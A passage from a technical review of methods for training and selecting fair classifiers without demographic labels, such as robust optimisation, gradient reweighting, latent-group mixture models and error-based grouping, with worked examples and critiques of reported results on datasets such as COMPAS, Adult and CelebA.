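With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the second term is about 3.0σ. For any model, the average loss of a group that makes up a tenth of the population is at most σ/√0.1, or about 3.2σ, so the guarantee adds very little at these values. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) also points out that the training algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data.

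The experimental results are better. The two larger tests were to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and to detect toxic comments in CivilComments, a set of online comments. Each had 16 overlapping groups. The table shows accuracy for the worst group:

| Training | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with outlier removal | 72.2% | 68.0% |
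| Chi-squared DRO | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Chi-squared DRO with outlier removal | 68.3% | 67.2% |

Outlier removal changed the result of chi-squared DRO on CelebA by well under the margin of error. Overall accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.0% with ordinary training to 82.2% with the last method in the table.

These scores also depend on group labels. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied greatly between passes through the data, with a standard deviation of 17 points for CVaR even with outlier removal, and the researchers used labelled validation data to choose the best pass. They also chose the α and ε that gave the highest worst-group accuracy. The best α was about 0.25, but the smallest group made up only 0.8% of the data, so the formal bound did not cover it. At α = 0.2, worst-group accuracy was highest with ε = 0.005 and fell when ε was larger.

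### Weights from gradients

A high loss on an example does not show whether training on it will help anyone else, but the gradient of that loss gives some indication. The gradient measures how the loss responds to a small change in each model parameter, so two people with similar gradients benefit from similar changes to the model.

Li and colleagues use this in a method called intrinsic reweighting. For each batch, it works as follows:

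1. Find the α share of examples with the highest losses and average their gradients.
2. Multiply each example's gradient by that average, parameter by parameter, and add up the products.
3. Set negative totals to zero and rescale the rest so that they sum to one.
4. Use the results as weights when adjusting the model.

Suppose the model has two parameters and the average gradient of the worst-off share is (2, 1). Three people with gradients (1, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) get totals of 3, 1 and −2, and so weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The second person may have a low loss and still get weight. The third gets no weight even with a very high loss, because reducing that loss would make the model worse for most of the others in the worst-off share.

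Li and colleagues found that, on all four of their datasets, members of the group with the lowest accuracy tended to receive higher weights than other people, although the two distributions overlapped. Members of this group were also more common among the most heavily weighted examples than under Blind Pareto Fairness, an earlier method that gives higher weights to examples with higher losses.

With groups defined by race and sex, worst-group accuracy on Adult was 79.8% for intrinsic reweighting, 76.9% for Blind Pareto Fairness and about 70% for both CVaR and chi-squared DRO. A method that used the true groups reached 81.2%. Most people in Adult are not high earners, so a model can have high accuracy even if it finds few of those who are. The researchers therefore also used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of high earners the model finds with the share of its positive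 predictions that are right. For the worst group, F1 was 0.50 with intrinsic reweighting, 0.41 with Blind Pareto Fairness and 0.16 with DRO.

The comparison includes no ordinarily trained model, so the gain over ordinary training is unknown. Li and colleagues also calculated α from the true groups (4.78% for Adult), which a service without group labels could not do. If the examples in the worst-off share are mostly errors, the average gradient will point the wrong way and distort the weights. A variant therefore clusters the gradients and drops isolated examples first, but this may also drop members of a very small group. Computing a gradient for every person also takes a lot of computation, and for CelebA the researchers used only the last few layers of the network.

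Another method spreads weight between similar people. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients*, describe each person by the network's last internal representation multiplied by the size of the prediction error. They link each person to the K people with the most similar descriptions, and an adversary computes weights by combining information across these links. Their printed formula contradicts the text by linking distant people instead. If a mislabelled person would get a weight of 4 without the links and three neighbours would get 1 each, simple averaging reduces the 4 to 1.75.

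They argue that gradients identify demographic groups better than features do, because gradients add information about the model's errors. But multiplying features by the error can also destroy information, since anyone whom the model predicts almost perfectly gets a gradient close to zero, whatever their group.

The largest test predicted future diagnoses from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, and measured the accuracy of the model's top 20 suggestions. For the worst group defined by sex, age and race, the method raised accuracy from 19.3% with ordinary training to 20.5%, compared with 19.6% for ARL, but it lowered overall accuracy from 24.6% to 23.3%. On a dataset of insurance claims, it raised the worst group's AUC from 48.3% to 50.3%, but the "protected attributes" were anonymous columns that the researchers picked with a statistical test. When 10% of labels were deliberately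 made wrong, the method lost less of its advantage than its competitors did. Like DORO, it relied on group labels for validation, because training stopped when the worst group's score no longer improved.

### Limits on averages

All of these methods change the weights of people in the training data. Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification*, propose a method called SPECTRE that defines the uncertainty set by averages instead. It first converts each person's features x into a list of waves, cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x), with frequencies ω drawn at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. These are known as random Fourier features. The uncertainty set then contains every distribution p that satisfies, for each wave Φ_j, calculated separately for each outcome,

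| E_p[Φ_j] − average of Φ_j in the data | ≤ λ₀ √(v_j / N)

where v_j is the variance of the feature and N is the number of people. The classifier minimises the largest expected error rate over this set. The worst-case distribution can include kinds of people who are absent from the data, but it cannot pile its weight onto a few outliers if that would shift the averages too far. Because the limits depend on features, it also cannot simply consist of everyone the model gets wrong, so the method can work with right-or-wrong losses directly.

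The frequency setting σ controls how fine a pattern the model can fit. In a simulation with a 10% minority, worst-group accuracy was 53% at the lowest σ, where the decision boundary was almost a straight line that suited the majority. It reached 80% at a moderate σ and fell to 47% at the highest, where the model fitted noise. Barrainkua and colleagues tune the method by trying ten values of σ with λ₀ fixed at 0.3, keeping the best, and then trying ten values of λ₀. They select values using overall accuracy or the error rate for each outcome, neither of which requires group labels.

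The tighter set leaves out most real groups. With 10,000 people and λ₀ = 0.3, each average can move by only 0.003 standard deviations, and most real groups differ from the population by far more than that. The set's worst case therefore does not bound their risk, whereas CVaR's set includes every group above the chosen size. Barrainkua and colleagues provide a linear program that bounds each group's error if the population shifts within the set, but it requires group labels for some of the data. They describe SPECTRE without labels as a proxy for worst-group training.

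SPECTRE was tested on census survey data from 20 US states, predicting employment and income. It had the highest average worst-group accuracy and the smallest spread between states, even compared with methods that used the true groups. XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, was the most accurate overall. Compared with XGBoost, SPECTRE improved results for the most vulnerable groups by up to 20–40% and reduced overall accuracy by at most 1–4%. This is the broadest test of any method here, but some worst-group figures may rest on very few people, since some racial groups make up less than 0.2% of the sample in a state such as Vermont.

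The advantage was less clear on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 bank customers. With groups defined by sex and marital status, the best version of SPECTRE had a worst-group accuracy of 62.0%, compared with 60.9% for ARL and 54.7% for logistic regression. The standard deviation across runs was about seven points. SPECTRE's overall accuracy was 70.6%, barely above the 70% achieved by calling every customer a good risk. The rate of favourable predictions still differed between groups by 18 points, compared with 21 for logistic regression, so a lender seeking demographic parity would have gained little.

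### Five results on COMPAS

All five studies used COMPAS. The table shows the score for the worst group in each:

| Study | Measure | Groups | Ordinary training | Chi-squared DRO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lahoti and colleagues | AUC | Race and sex | 67.4% | 57.2% | 65.8% |
| *DORO* | Accuracy | White, other, men, women | 68.8% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Accuracy | Four combinations of race and sex | – | 47.7% | 64.6% |
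| Luo and colleagues | AUC | Sex, age and race | 41.1% | 44.2% | 44.9% |
| Barrainkua and colleagues | Accuracy | Six racial groups | 59.5% | 36.6% | 53.9–59.0% |

Nearly all the new methods look impressive compared with DRO, but DRO's own accuracy ranges from 37% to 67%. Some of this variation comes from the choice of groups, since a group containing half the population is much easier to serve than a racial group with only a few members. Tuning probably explains much of the rest. Li and colleagues fixed α at the size of the smallest group, whereas the DORO experiments searched for the α that gave the best worst-group accuracy.

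Ordinary training is a harder baseline to beat, and the gains over it are small or negative. Only the gradient graph improved the worst group's score by more than one point, but it reduced overall AUC from 64.3% to 57.2% and still ranked the worst group less accurately than random guessing would. For SPECTRE, the tuning rule with the best overall accuracy (68.2%) gave the lowest worst-group accuracy in the range.

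Lahoti and colleagues blame noisy records of reoffending and the weak link between race and the other data. Their linear model used that other data to predict race and was correct for only 61% of defendants. Barrainkua and colleagues trained a separate model for each racial group and found a more basic obstacle, which was that most of these models predicted poorly even for the group they were trained on. This suggests that changing the weights would not have helped.

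## Learning hidden groups with latent-variable models

Latent-variable models sort people into groups, whereas robust training only changes how much each person counts. The models infer the missing group label from patterns in the recorded data. A trainer can then use the inferred groups in place of the real ones, for instance by lowering the loss of whichever group fares worst. This helps a protected group only if one of the inferred groups resembles it.

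### Mixture models and expectation maximisation

A mixture model assumes that the population consists of K groups, each with its own distribution of features. If group k makes up a share π_k of the population and its features have density f_k, the density of the whole population is

p(x) = Σ π_k f_k(x)

The data contain x but not the group. If the analyst knew who belonged to each group, estimating the shares and densities would be easy. If the analyst knew the shares and densities, Bayes' rule would give everyone's membership probabilities. Expectation maximisation (EM), which Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin published in 1977, alternates between the two:

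1. Guess who belongs to each group.
2. Fit each group's share and distribution, counting each person in proportion to their membership probability.
3. Use the fitted distributions to update everyone's probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose a bank records one feature for 1,000 customers, with a value of 0 for 450 of them, 4 for another 450 and 3 for the remaining 100. The analyst fits two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and starts by guessing that everyone at 0 or 3 belongs to a lower group and everyone at 4 to an upper group. The group averages are then 0.55 and 4. A value of 3 is much closer to 4 than to 0.55, so Bayes' rule gives the customers at 3 a 91% probability of belonging to the upper group. Refitting lowers the upper average to 3.83 and raises that probability to 98%. The averages soon settle at about 0 and 3.8, with about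 550 people in the upper group.

### Why a latent group may stand for the wrong people

Now suppose the 900 customers at 0 and 4 belong to the majority and the 100 at 3 belong to a minority. Nearly the whole minority is in the upper group, where it makes up 18% of the members, compared with 10% of all customers. But the other 82% of that group belong to the majority.

This can defeat the purpose of learning the groups. Suppose a credit model makes errors on 20% of the customers at 0, 10% of those at 4 and 40% of the minority. Its error rate is then 20% in the lower group and 15% in the upper one. Training for the worst latent group would concentrate on the lower group, which contains almost no minority members. Measuring disparity between the latent groups would also understate the problem, since their error rates differ by about 5 points, while the true gap between the minority (40%) and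 the majority (15%) is 25 points.

Merging groups can also create patterns that exist in neither of them. If 90% of the customers at 4 and 60% of those at 3 would repay, the feature predicts repayment within the upper group but not within either of the two sets of people who form it. *Bayesian Distilled Clustering for High-Dimensional Mixture Models* (2026) reports this effect in simulations. In one setting with three groups, where the inferred groups matched the true ones poorly, 24% of the links the method found between variables were false, compared with a target of 10%.

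A three-group fit would separate the minority in this example if the values were as tightly bunched as described. Even then, the output would not show that the group at 3 is the minority or that the other two groups belong together.

### What the data can determine

A mixture model is identifiable if only one set of groups fits the distribution of the data, apart from how the groups are numbered. A single yes-or-no feature is not enough to identify the groups. If half of all customers have the feature, there could be two equal groups with rates of 40% and 60%, or one group with 20% of customers and a rate of 90% and another with 80% of customers and a rate of 40%.

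*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) gives a quick test of whether data can uniquely determine the hidden groups when features are categorical and independent within each group. The number of unknowns must not exceed the number of frequencies the data supply. Two groups with two yes-or-no features fail, with five unknowns and three frequencies, but adding a third such feature gives seven of each, which passes. Passing does not guarantee a unique answer. Three groups with four yes-or-no features have 14 unknowns and 15 frequencies, yet different sets of groups can fit equally well.

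Groups can also be identifiable but overlap too much for anyone to tell their members apart. Suppose the customers' values spread around 0, 3 and 4 with a standard deviation of 1. Even a model with the correct three averages and shares would give a customer at 3 only a 26% probability of belonging to the minority, because so many majority customers have similar values. The minority is not the most probable group at any value.

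Lin and Booth derive how far apart the averages must be to avoid this. For three bell curves with the same spread, the most probable group is right at least 95% of the time if every pair of averages differs by at least

1.96 + √(1.96² + 2 ln r)

standard deviations, where r is the largest group's share divided by the smallest's. In the customer example r is 4.5, so the required distance is 4.6, and the actual distance between the minority and its nearest neighbours is 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so somewhat closer groups may also do.

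Features that separate groups this well create a different problem for Lin and Booth's method, which makes predictions fairer by subtracting from each feature the part that the inferred groups predict. If two equally sized groups differ by four standard deviations on a feature, group membership accounts for 80% of its variance, so the subtraction would remove most of the feature.

In their tests on real data, latent groups matched protected groups only loosely. They fitted two-group mixtures and measured how well the membership probabilities ranked members of the protected group above non-members. The AUC, which would be 50% for guessing, was 70% for sex in the Adult data, 62% for race in COMPAS and 57% for sex in a dataset of heart patients. The Adult mixture used age, marital status and relationship status. A classifier trained on recorded sex would probably do much better, because relationship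 status includes the values "husband" and "wife".

On Adult, the adjusted model was 83.7% accurate, compared with 85.6% for ordinary training, and the gap in error rates fell from 4.6 points to 2.5. Lin and Booth also report a demographic gap of 5.8 points for their method, compared with 8.9 for ordinary training. But this gap is a distance between the inferred groups, so it does not show how men and women fared.

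### The number of groups and the starting guess

Analysts often choose the number of groups with a score such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which improves with a closer fit and worsens with every extra parameter. The chosen number estimates how many bell curves describe the features, which may differ from the number of protected groups. For example, incomes in a single population are usually skewed, so two bell curves may fit them better than one.

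EM can also find different groups depending on the initial guess. Suppose 400 people have two features, with 100 people at each corner of a square: (0, 0), (0, 4), (4, 0) and (4, 4). If the initial guess for a two-group fit splits the square into left and right halves, EM keeps that split, and it does the same with top and bottom halves. If the first feature reflects sex and the second reflects age, the initial guess determines whether the latent groups are women and men or old and young. Practitioners usually try many initial guesses and keep the best fit, but that doesn't help here because the two fits are equally good.

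The choice of algorithm also affects the groups found. *Robust Inference Methods for Latent Group Panel Models under Possible Group Non-Separation* (2025) used three methods to divide the same data on research spending into three groups. The group sizes were 65, 63 and 163 with the first method, 95, 8 and 188 with the second, and 230, 58 and 3 with the third.

Standard significance tests do not reveal the problem, because the algorithm has already chosen groups that differ. If an analyst splits a single normally distributed group at its midpoint, the averages of the two halves differ by 1.6 standard deviations. In the research-spending data, standard tests found strong evidence of differences with all three methods. After a correction for how the groups were chosen, only one of the nine pairwise comparisons remained clearly significant.

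### ROME: a mixture of regressions

*Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness under Latent Heterogeneity* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) combines latent groups with worst-group training in a method called ROME (robust mixture ensemble). ROME needs sensitive attributes such as race, sex and age during development, so a lender that lacks this data cannot use it. It is meant for organisations that have these attributes but do not know which combinations of them matter.

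The first version, ROME-EM, fits a separate linear regression for each latent group. A person's probability of belonging to a group depends on their sensitive attributes and on how well the group's regression predicts their outcome. Suppose the attributes give someone an even chance of belonging to either of two groups, and the two regressions miss that person's outcome by 1 and by 2. The person's weights in the two groups are then proportional to e^(−1²/2) and e^(−2²/2), which gives 82% for the first group and 18% for the second. The algorithm refits both regressions with these weights and repeats.

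It then combines the regressions into one formula for everyone:

Ŷ = Σ v_j f_j(X)

Here f_j is the regression for group j. The weights v_j are positive, add up to one and do not depend on the person. The algorithm chooses them to minimise the average squared prediction, subject to a limit on how far they can differ from equal weights. Without this limit, the choice maximises the lowest share of variance explained in any mix of the groups. The combined formula then keeps only the effects the groups have in common, so it ignores a feature if an extra unit of it raises the outcome by 3 in one group and lowers it by 1 in the other.

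The stated aim is to minimise the highest error, which is not the same as maximising the lowest explained variance. Suppose a feature with a variance of 1 has an effect of 3 in one group and 1 in the other. The combined formula uses an effect of 1, which adds 4 to the first group's squared error and nothing to the second's. Equal weights would give an effect of 2, which adds only 1 to each group's squared error, so the limit on the weights matters a great deal.

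Liu and colleagues tested ROME-EM on simulated data with 8,000 people in four latent groups, 15 ordinary features and five sensitive attributes. Over 100 runs, the estimated effects for each group clustered near the true ones. The average squared error for the worst group was 36.56 with a single regression and 32.59, or 11% lower, with the best of 27 limits on the weights.

This result is less impressive than it appears. The simulated outcomes contain very little noise, so a model given everyone's true group could reach an error of about 0.01. The coefficients printed in the paper imply that predicting zero for everyone would give a worst-group error of about 33, almost the same as the robust model's. Liu and colleagues also deliberately made only half of the starting labels wrong, whereas random guesses among four groups would be wrong about three quarters of the time.

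On real data, ROME-EM sometimes failed to converge or gave every group nearly the same regression, which amounts to having no groups.

### ROME: a gate and experts

The second version, ROME-MoE, replaces the regressions with a mixture of experts. Each expert is a small neural network that predicts the outcome from the non-sensitive features. Another network, the gate, receives the sensitive attributes and decides how much weight each expert gets for each person. One variant also gives the gate the other features. All the networks train together to minimise

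(1 − c) × average loss + c × loss of the worst latent group

with c = 0.05 in the main experiments. The loss of a latent group covers everyone to whom the gate gives a weight above 0.1 for that expert.

This calculation can hide a badly served group because the algorithm multiplies each squared error by the person's weight but then divides by the number of people instead of their total weight. If everyone in a group has a squared error of 10 and a weight of 0.2, the calculated loss is 2. A group whose members all have a squared error of 4 and a weight of 1 would count as worse off, with a loss of 4.

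Liu and colleagues tried the method on first-year grades at US law schools, violent crime rates in US communities and incomes from a census survey. The table gives the average squared error for the worst group, over ten runs:

| Model | Law school | Crime | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no sensitive attributes | 0.830 | 0.0326 | 0.0053 |
| Loss limits for known groups | 0.827 | 0.0298 | 0.0053 |
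| Ordinary network with sensitive attributes | 0.818 | 0.0285 | 0.0046 |
| ROME, gate with sensitive attributes only | 0.814 | 0.0287 | 0.0047 |
| ROME, gate with all features | 0.813 | 0.0271 | 0.0049 |

The test grouped law students by sex and age, communities in the crime data by Hispanic and youth population shares, and people in the income data by race. ROME beat the methods in the first two rows on every dataset. ARL, which also excluded the sensitive attributes, did about as well as the method in the second row. But an ordinary network given the sensitive attributes achieved at least two thirds of ROME's improvement on the law and crime data, and slightly more than ROME's full improvement on the income data. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using the sensitive attributes, with a smaller contribution from the latent groups and the robust loss.

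The choice of evaluation groups also changes the result. With communities grouped by their Black and Hispanic population shares, the gate that used only sensitive attributes had a worst-group error of 0.0407, compared with 0.0379 for the method with known groups.

Liu and colleagues classify ROME-MoE as fair because its experts never receive the sensitive attributes. However, its gate needs those attributes for every new person. Two applicants with identical finances but different races could therefore get different predictions, which rules the model out for credit scoring in the US. ROME-EM avoids this problem if the analyst leaves sensitive attributes out of its regressions, because its final weights are the same for everyone.

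### Inferring a proxy from a causal graph

If the sensitive attribute is missing altogether, causal assumptions can narrow down what a hidden variable might represent. *Fairness without the sensitive attribute via Causal Variational Autoencoder* (Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, 2021) presents a method called SRCVAE, which requires an expert to divide the features into those that the sensitive attribute does not affect, x_c, and those that it does, x_d. In the Adult data, with sex as the missing attribute, x_c consists of race, age and native country, and x_d consists of education, type of work and the remaining features.

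If this causal graph is right and complete, then race, age, native country and sex together account for the systematic differences in education, work and income. Whatever race, age and native country leave unexplained should therefore contain information about sex. SRCVAE extracts it with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together:

1. An encoder converts each person's features and outcome into a short list of numbers z, with some random variation.
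2. A decoder uses z and x_c to reconstruct x_d and the outcome.
3. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping the values of z close to a standard bell curve.
4. A penalty discourages any dependence between z and x_c.

The decoder already has x_c, so z mainly needs to hold what x_c cannot explain. In practice some of x_c still leaks into z, which is why step 4 is needed. The penalty uses the Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) coefficient, the highest correlation that any transformations of two variables can produce:

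HGR(U, V) = max over f and g of corr(f(U), g(V))

The HGR coefficient is zero only if U and V are independent. If U is symmetric around zero and V = U², for example, their ordinary correlation is zero but their HGR coefficient is 1. Two more neural networks act as an adversary and search for the f and g that maximize the correlation, while the autoencoder adjusts z to reduce it. On Adult, the penalty cut the dependence between z and x_c from 82% to 23%, and men and women became much easier to distinguish in a plot of z.

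A second stage trains the model that will make the decisions. It minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the HGR coefficient between the predictions and z, using 200 random draws of z for each person. The penalty pushes the predictions towards demographic parity. For equalised odds, the second stage applies the penalty separately to people with each outcome. Computing z requires the outcome, which is unknown when a decision is made, but the finished model does not need z.

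On Adult, the penalty raised the ratio between the two sexes' rates of favourable predictions from 29.5% to 83.1%, where 100% would mean demographic parity, with a small loss of accuracy. On Adult and on a dataset of credit defaults, SRCVAE was more accurate than other methods that did not use the sensitive attribute at nearly every level of fairness, though less accurate than a method that used the true attribute. A list of several numbers worked better than a single number, and the best length was five for Adult and three for the default data.

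Grari and colleagues prove that the predictions' dependence on the sensitive attribute cannot exceed their dependence on z if z contains the sensitive attribute. The guarantee does not apply if z captures only part of the attribute.

The opposite error, in which z captures more than sex, is just as likely. Anything else that affects education and income but is missing from x_c will also end up in z. Grari and colleagues give the example of race, which would leak into the proxy for sex if the data did not record it. Parental wealth, health and ability, which Adult does not record, leak in the same way. The penalty then removes useful information unrelated to sex, making the model less accurate than necessary. No amount of data can separate these influences, because two hidden causes with the same effects on the recorded features are interchangeable.

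### Clusters and errors as groups

Another line of research, which began with image classifiers that learn shortcuts, looks for hidden groups inside a trained neural network. The standard test, Waterbirds, consists of composite photographs in which 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A classifier can do well in training by recognising the background, but it then fails on the few birds shown against the other background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the CelebA blond-hair task, the smallest group is blond men, at 0.9% of the training images.

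GEORGE, which Nimit Sohoni and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains an ordinary classifier and clusters the images by that classifier's internal representations. It then trains a second classifier to minimise the highest loss in any cluster. *Just Train Twice* (JTT), published a year later, trains a classifier briefly and, instead of clustering, collects the examples it gets wrong. It then trains again with much more weight on those examples, up to 50 times as much in some tests.

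Error-based grouping works when mistakes are concentrated in the minority. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate the minority's share of the mistakes for a classifier that relies almost entirely on a shortcut. Let ρ be the share of examples for which the shortcut gives the right answer, and ε the chance that the classifier departs from the shortcut. Then

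minority share of errors = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, 1,000 images include 950 birds in their usual place and 50 in the wrong place. The classifier gets 19 of the first group and 49 of the second wrong, so the minority accounts for 72% of the errors but only 5% of the data.

Credit models' errors are seldom so concentrated in one group. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of applicants, and a lender's model is wrong about 30% of them and about 15% of everyone else. Of every 1,000 applicants, it misclassifies 30 from the minority and 135 from the majority. The minority accounts for 18% of the errors, so JTT would give most of the extra weight to the majority.

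Garg and colleagues extend error-based grouping with neural classification trees. After a brief first round of training, the method sends correctly classified examples to an "easy" branch and the rest to a "hard" one, and trains a separate output for each branch. It can repeat the split, and the accuracy of its inferred groups determines when it stops. The finished tree also assigns new images to a branch.

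The hard branches captured 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men, but a hard branch can still contain more majority than minority examples. The easy branch for blond hair kept only 74% of blond women. If the same rates held in the training data, the hard branch would contain about 1,000 blond men and up to 5,900 blond women.

The table compares published accuracies for the worst group. The test conditions differ somewhat between papers:

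| Method | Source of the groups | Use of true group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | None | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| GEORGE | Clusters of representations | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| JTT | Early errors | Tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| ExMap | Clusters of heatmaps | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Neural classification trees | Repeated errors | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| ProME | Weak support for the label | Tuning and last layer | 93.1% | 89.3% |
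| Group DRO | True groups | Training and tuning | 90.7% | 89.3% |

*Beyond Metadata* (2026), a study of medical images, describes ExMap as a method that clusters heatmaps showing which parts of an image influenced the prediction. Group DRO minimises the highest loss over the true groups.

The latest methods nearly match or exceed group DRO, but they reduce overall accuracy. On CelebA, it was 88.4% with neural classification trees and 95.7% with ordinary training. The tree method also depends on the minority being hard to classify at first. On a dataset of handwritten digits in which 8s were rare but not especially difficult, Garg and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 93.7% with the tree and 93.9% with ordinary training.

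The ProME row comes from *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The method scores each example by how much closer its representation is to the average for its own class than to the average for the other class. It splits the data at the median score and trains a model to work equally well on both halves. It then uses validation data with true group labels to refit the last layer and choose the best model.

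A median split limits how well the inferred groups can match a small minority. If the minority makes up 5% of the data, it can be at most 10% of either half. ProME's bound on the error rate of the true groups adds the total variation distance between each true group and the half that represents it. If the minority's distribution does not overlap with that of the other examples in its half, this distance is at least 0.9, so the bound allows an error rate above 90%. This guarantee therefore does not explain the good results in the table, and some of them probably come from the labelled validation data.

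A more cautious approach is to act only on clear evidence of a problem. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes SURE, a method that searches a model's internal representation for regions where the error rate is significantly high. SURE gives more weight to everyone in such a region, including people the model classified correctly, and changes nothing if it finds none. This should reduce the influence of isolated recording errors, but the survey notes that SURE cannot guarantee fairness for any specific demographic group.

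### Learning the groups and the classifiers together

GEORGE and JTT form their groups first and then train the final model. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) does both at once. A neural network assigns each person to one of K groups using non-sensitive features, and each group has its own logistic regression. The goal is for each group to do at least as well with its own classifier as with a single classifier for everyone, and at least as well as with any other group's classifier. The second condition is called envy-freeness. The method does not aim for parity or a low worst-group loss.

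The training objective has an odd side effect. With two groups, its contribution from each person works out as

(loss under the other group's classifier) − 3 × (loss under the person's own classifier)

The algorithm tries to maximize this quantity, which rises when a person's own classifier is right and, to a lesser extent, when the other group's classifier is wrong. A group can therefore become free of envy partly because the other group's classifier has got worse.

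In early experiments the network put most people into a single group, so Cai and colleagues added a penalty for unequal group sizes. With two equal groups, a minority that is 10% of the population can make up at most 20% of either group.

The table shows the overall accuracy with two groups, averaged over five random splits of each dataset:

| Dataset | One classifier | Separate classifiers by protected attribute | Learned groups |
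|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (race) | 81.3% | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| German Credit (sex) | 70.7% | 65.9% | 74.2% |
| Bank marketing (age) | 88.9% | 88.8% | 90.2% |

Learned groups beat a split by the protected attribute each time. But the comparison favours them, because the network that assigns people to groups makes the combined model far more flexible than a single logistic regression. A neural network without groups might have gained as much. On Adult, plain clustering followed by separate classifiers reached 82.9% accuracy. Accuracy also depended on the number of groups. It fell to 81.0% on Adult with four learned groups, slightly below that of one classifier for everyone.

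Cai and colleagues also report the share of people whose own classifier does no worse than any alternative, which was 91% on the Adult dataset. By this measure, a person counts as unharmed even if every classifier gets them wrong.

On COMPAS, one of the two learned groups had a much higher proportion of non-white men under 45, and the other had a much higher proportion of non-white women aged 25 to 45. The algorithm had separated non-white defendants by sex and age, so a guarantee that neither learned group envies the other would not establish how the model treats non-white defendants compared with white ones.

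## Choosing and auditing a model without complete group labels

A developer usually produces many candidate models by trying different settings and saving the network at several points in training, then picks one to use. Many methods that train without group labels still need them for this choice. The developer picks the candidate with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which is data held back from training, and this requires knowing the group of everyone in that set. A lender without labels cannot choose this way, so it may not get the accuracy published for these methods.

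### How many methods depend on labelled validation data

Comparison tables from 2025 show how common it is to use group labels for validation. *NeuronTune* (2025), which presents a method for making classifiers rely less on shortcuts, lists six earlier methods that use group labels only in validation, including JTT, and three that use none. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, give a similar table but choose the best version of every method, including ordinary training, by worst-group accuracy. This treats the methods equally but probably overstates how well they all perform.

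The tables do not always agree on which methods use group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) lists LfF, an error-based method, as using none, while Park and colleagues list it as needing them for validation.

The next table shows worst-group accuracy on the bird and blond-hair tasks described earlier, when models are selected with and without group labels. AFR retrains a network's last layer with more weight on examples the network fits badly. BAM exaggerates a first model's bias so that the minority is easier to identify from its errors.

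| Method | Waterbirds, labels | Waterbirds, no labels | CelebA, labels | CelebA, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 84.2% | 81.1% | 52.3% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 68.7% |
| BAM | 89.2% | 89.1% | 83.5% | 80.1% |

Without group labels, JTT loses 29 points on CelebA and is only 5 points above the 47.2% that *NeuronTune* lists for ordinary training. The label-free figures for JTT and AFR come from a paper proposing a competing method, so JTT and AFR may have been tuned less thoroughly than that method, but this is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

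### Selecting by the worst class

The label-free columns for JTT and AFR show models chosen by worst-class accuracy. The developer calculates accuracy separately for each class, such as blond and not blond, and picks the model whose lowest class accuracy is highest. When each group belongs to a single class, a class's accuracy is a weighted average of its groups' accuracies. Worst-group accuracy therefore cannot exceed worst-class accuracy, but it can be far below it.

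CelebA's validation set has 2,874 blond women and 182 blond men. Suppose one model correctly classifies 90% of these women and 50% of these men, while another correctly classifies 86% of both. Their accuracies on the blond class are 87.6% and 86%. If both models are more accurate on other hair colours than on blond, choosing the model with the highest worst-class accuracy selects the first, even though it misclassifies half the blond men.

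In Waterbirds, the validation set has 133 waterbirds over land and 133 over water, so a model that fails on either background has much lower accuracy on the waterbird class. The training set has 56 waterbirds over land and 1,057 over water. Whoever balanced the validation set had to know the backgrounds, so the set contains group information even if the developer never sees a group label. A bank that holds back a random tenth of its loans for validation would get roughly the same imbalance as in its training data.

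The same caveat applies to a result in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). Its method reached 90.9% on Waterbirds with group labels in the validation set and 89.3% without them, when the researchers selected models by average accuracy. The paper limits the conclusion to cases where validation data resemble the test data.

Some methods do well with worst-class selection even on CelebA. Evidential Alignment, which retrains the last layer with extra weight on mistakes the model is uncertain about, reached 84.4% accuracy on CelebA and 92.2% on Waterbirds. However, it trains on half of the validation set, and its accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 83.0% when the researchers gave it only a tenth.

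*NeuronTune* proposes a different score, based on activity inside the network. For each neuron and class, it subtracts the median activation on correctly classified examples from the median on misclassified ones. It adds up the absolute values of these differences and picks the model with the highest total, on the theory that a low total indicates memorisation. On CelebA, the method did about as well when models were selected by the simpler worst-class accuracy (83.0%) as when they were selected by this score (83.1%).

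### Selecting by inferred groups

A developer can also infer groups in the validation data and pick the model that does best on the worst of them. XRM does this by training two networks on different halves of the data and using each one's mistakes on the other half to assign groups. Wang and colleagues, who developed the median-split method ProME, compared published results by label use. The table shows the method with the highest average worst-group accuracy in each category, across Waterbirds, CelebA and the toxic-comment dataset CivilComments:

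| Use of true group labels | Best method | Average |
|---|---|---|
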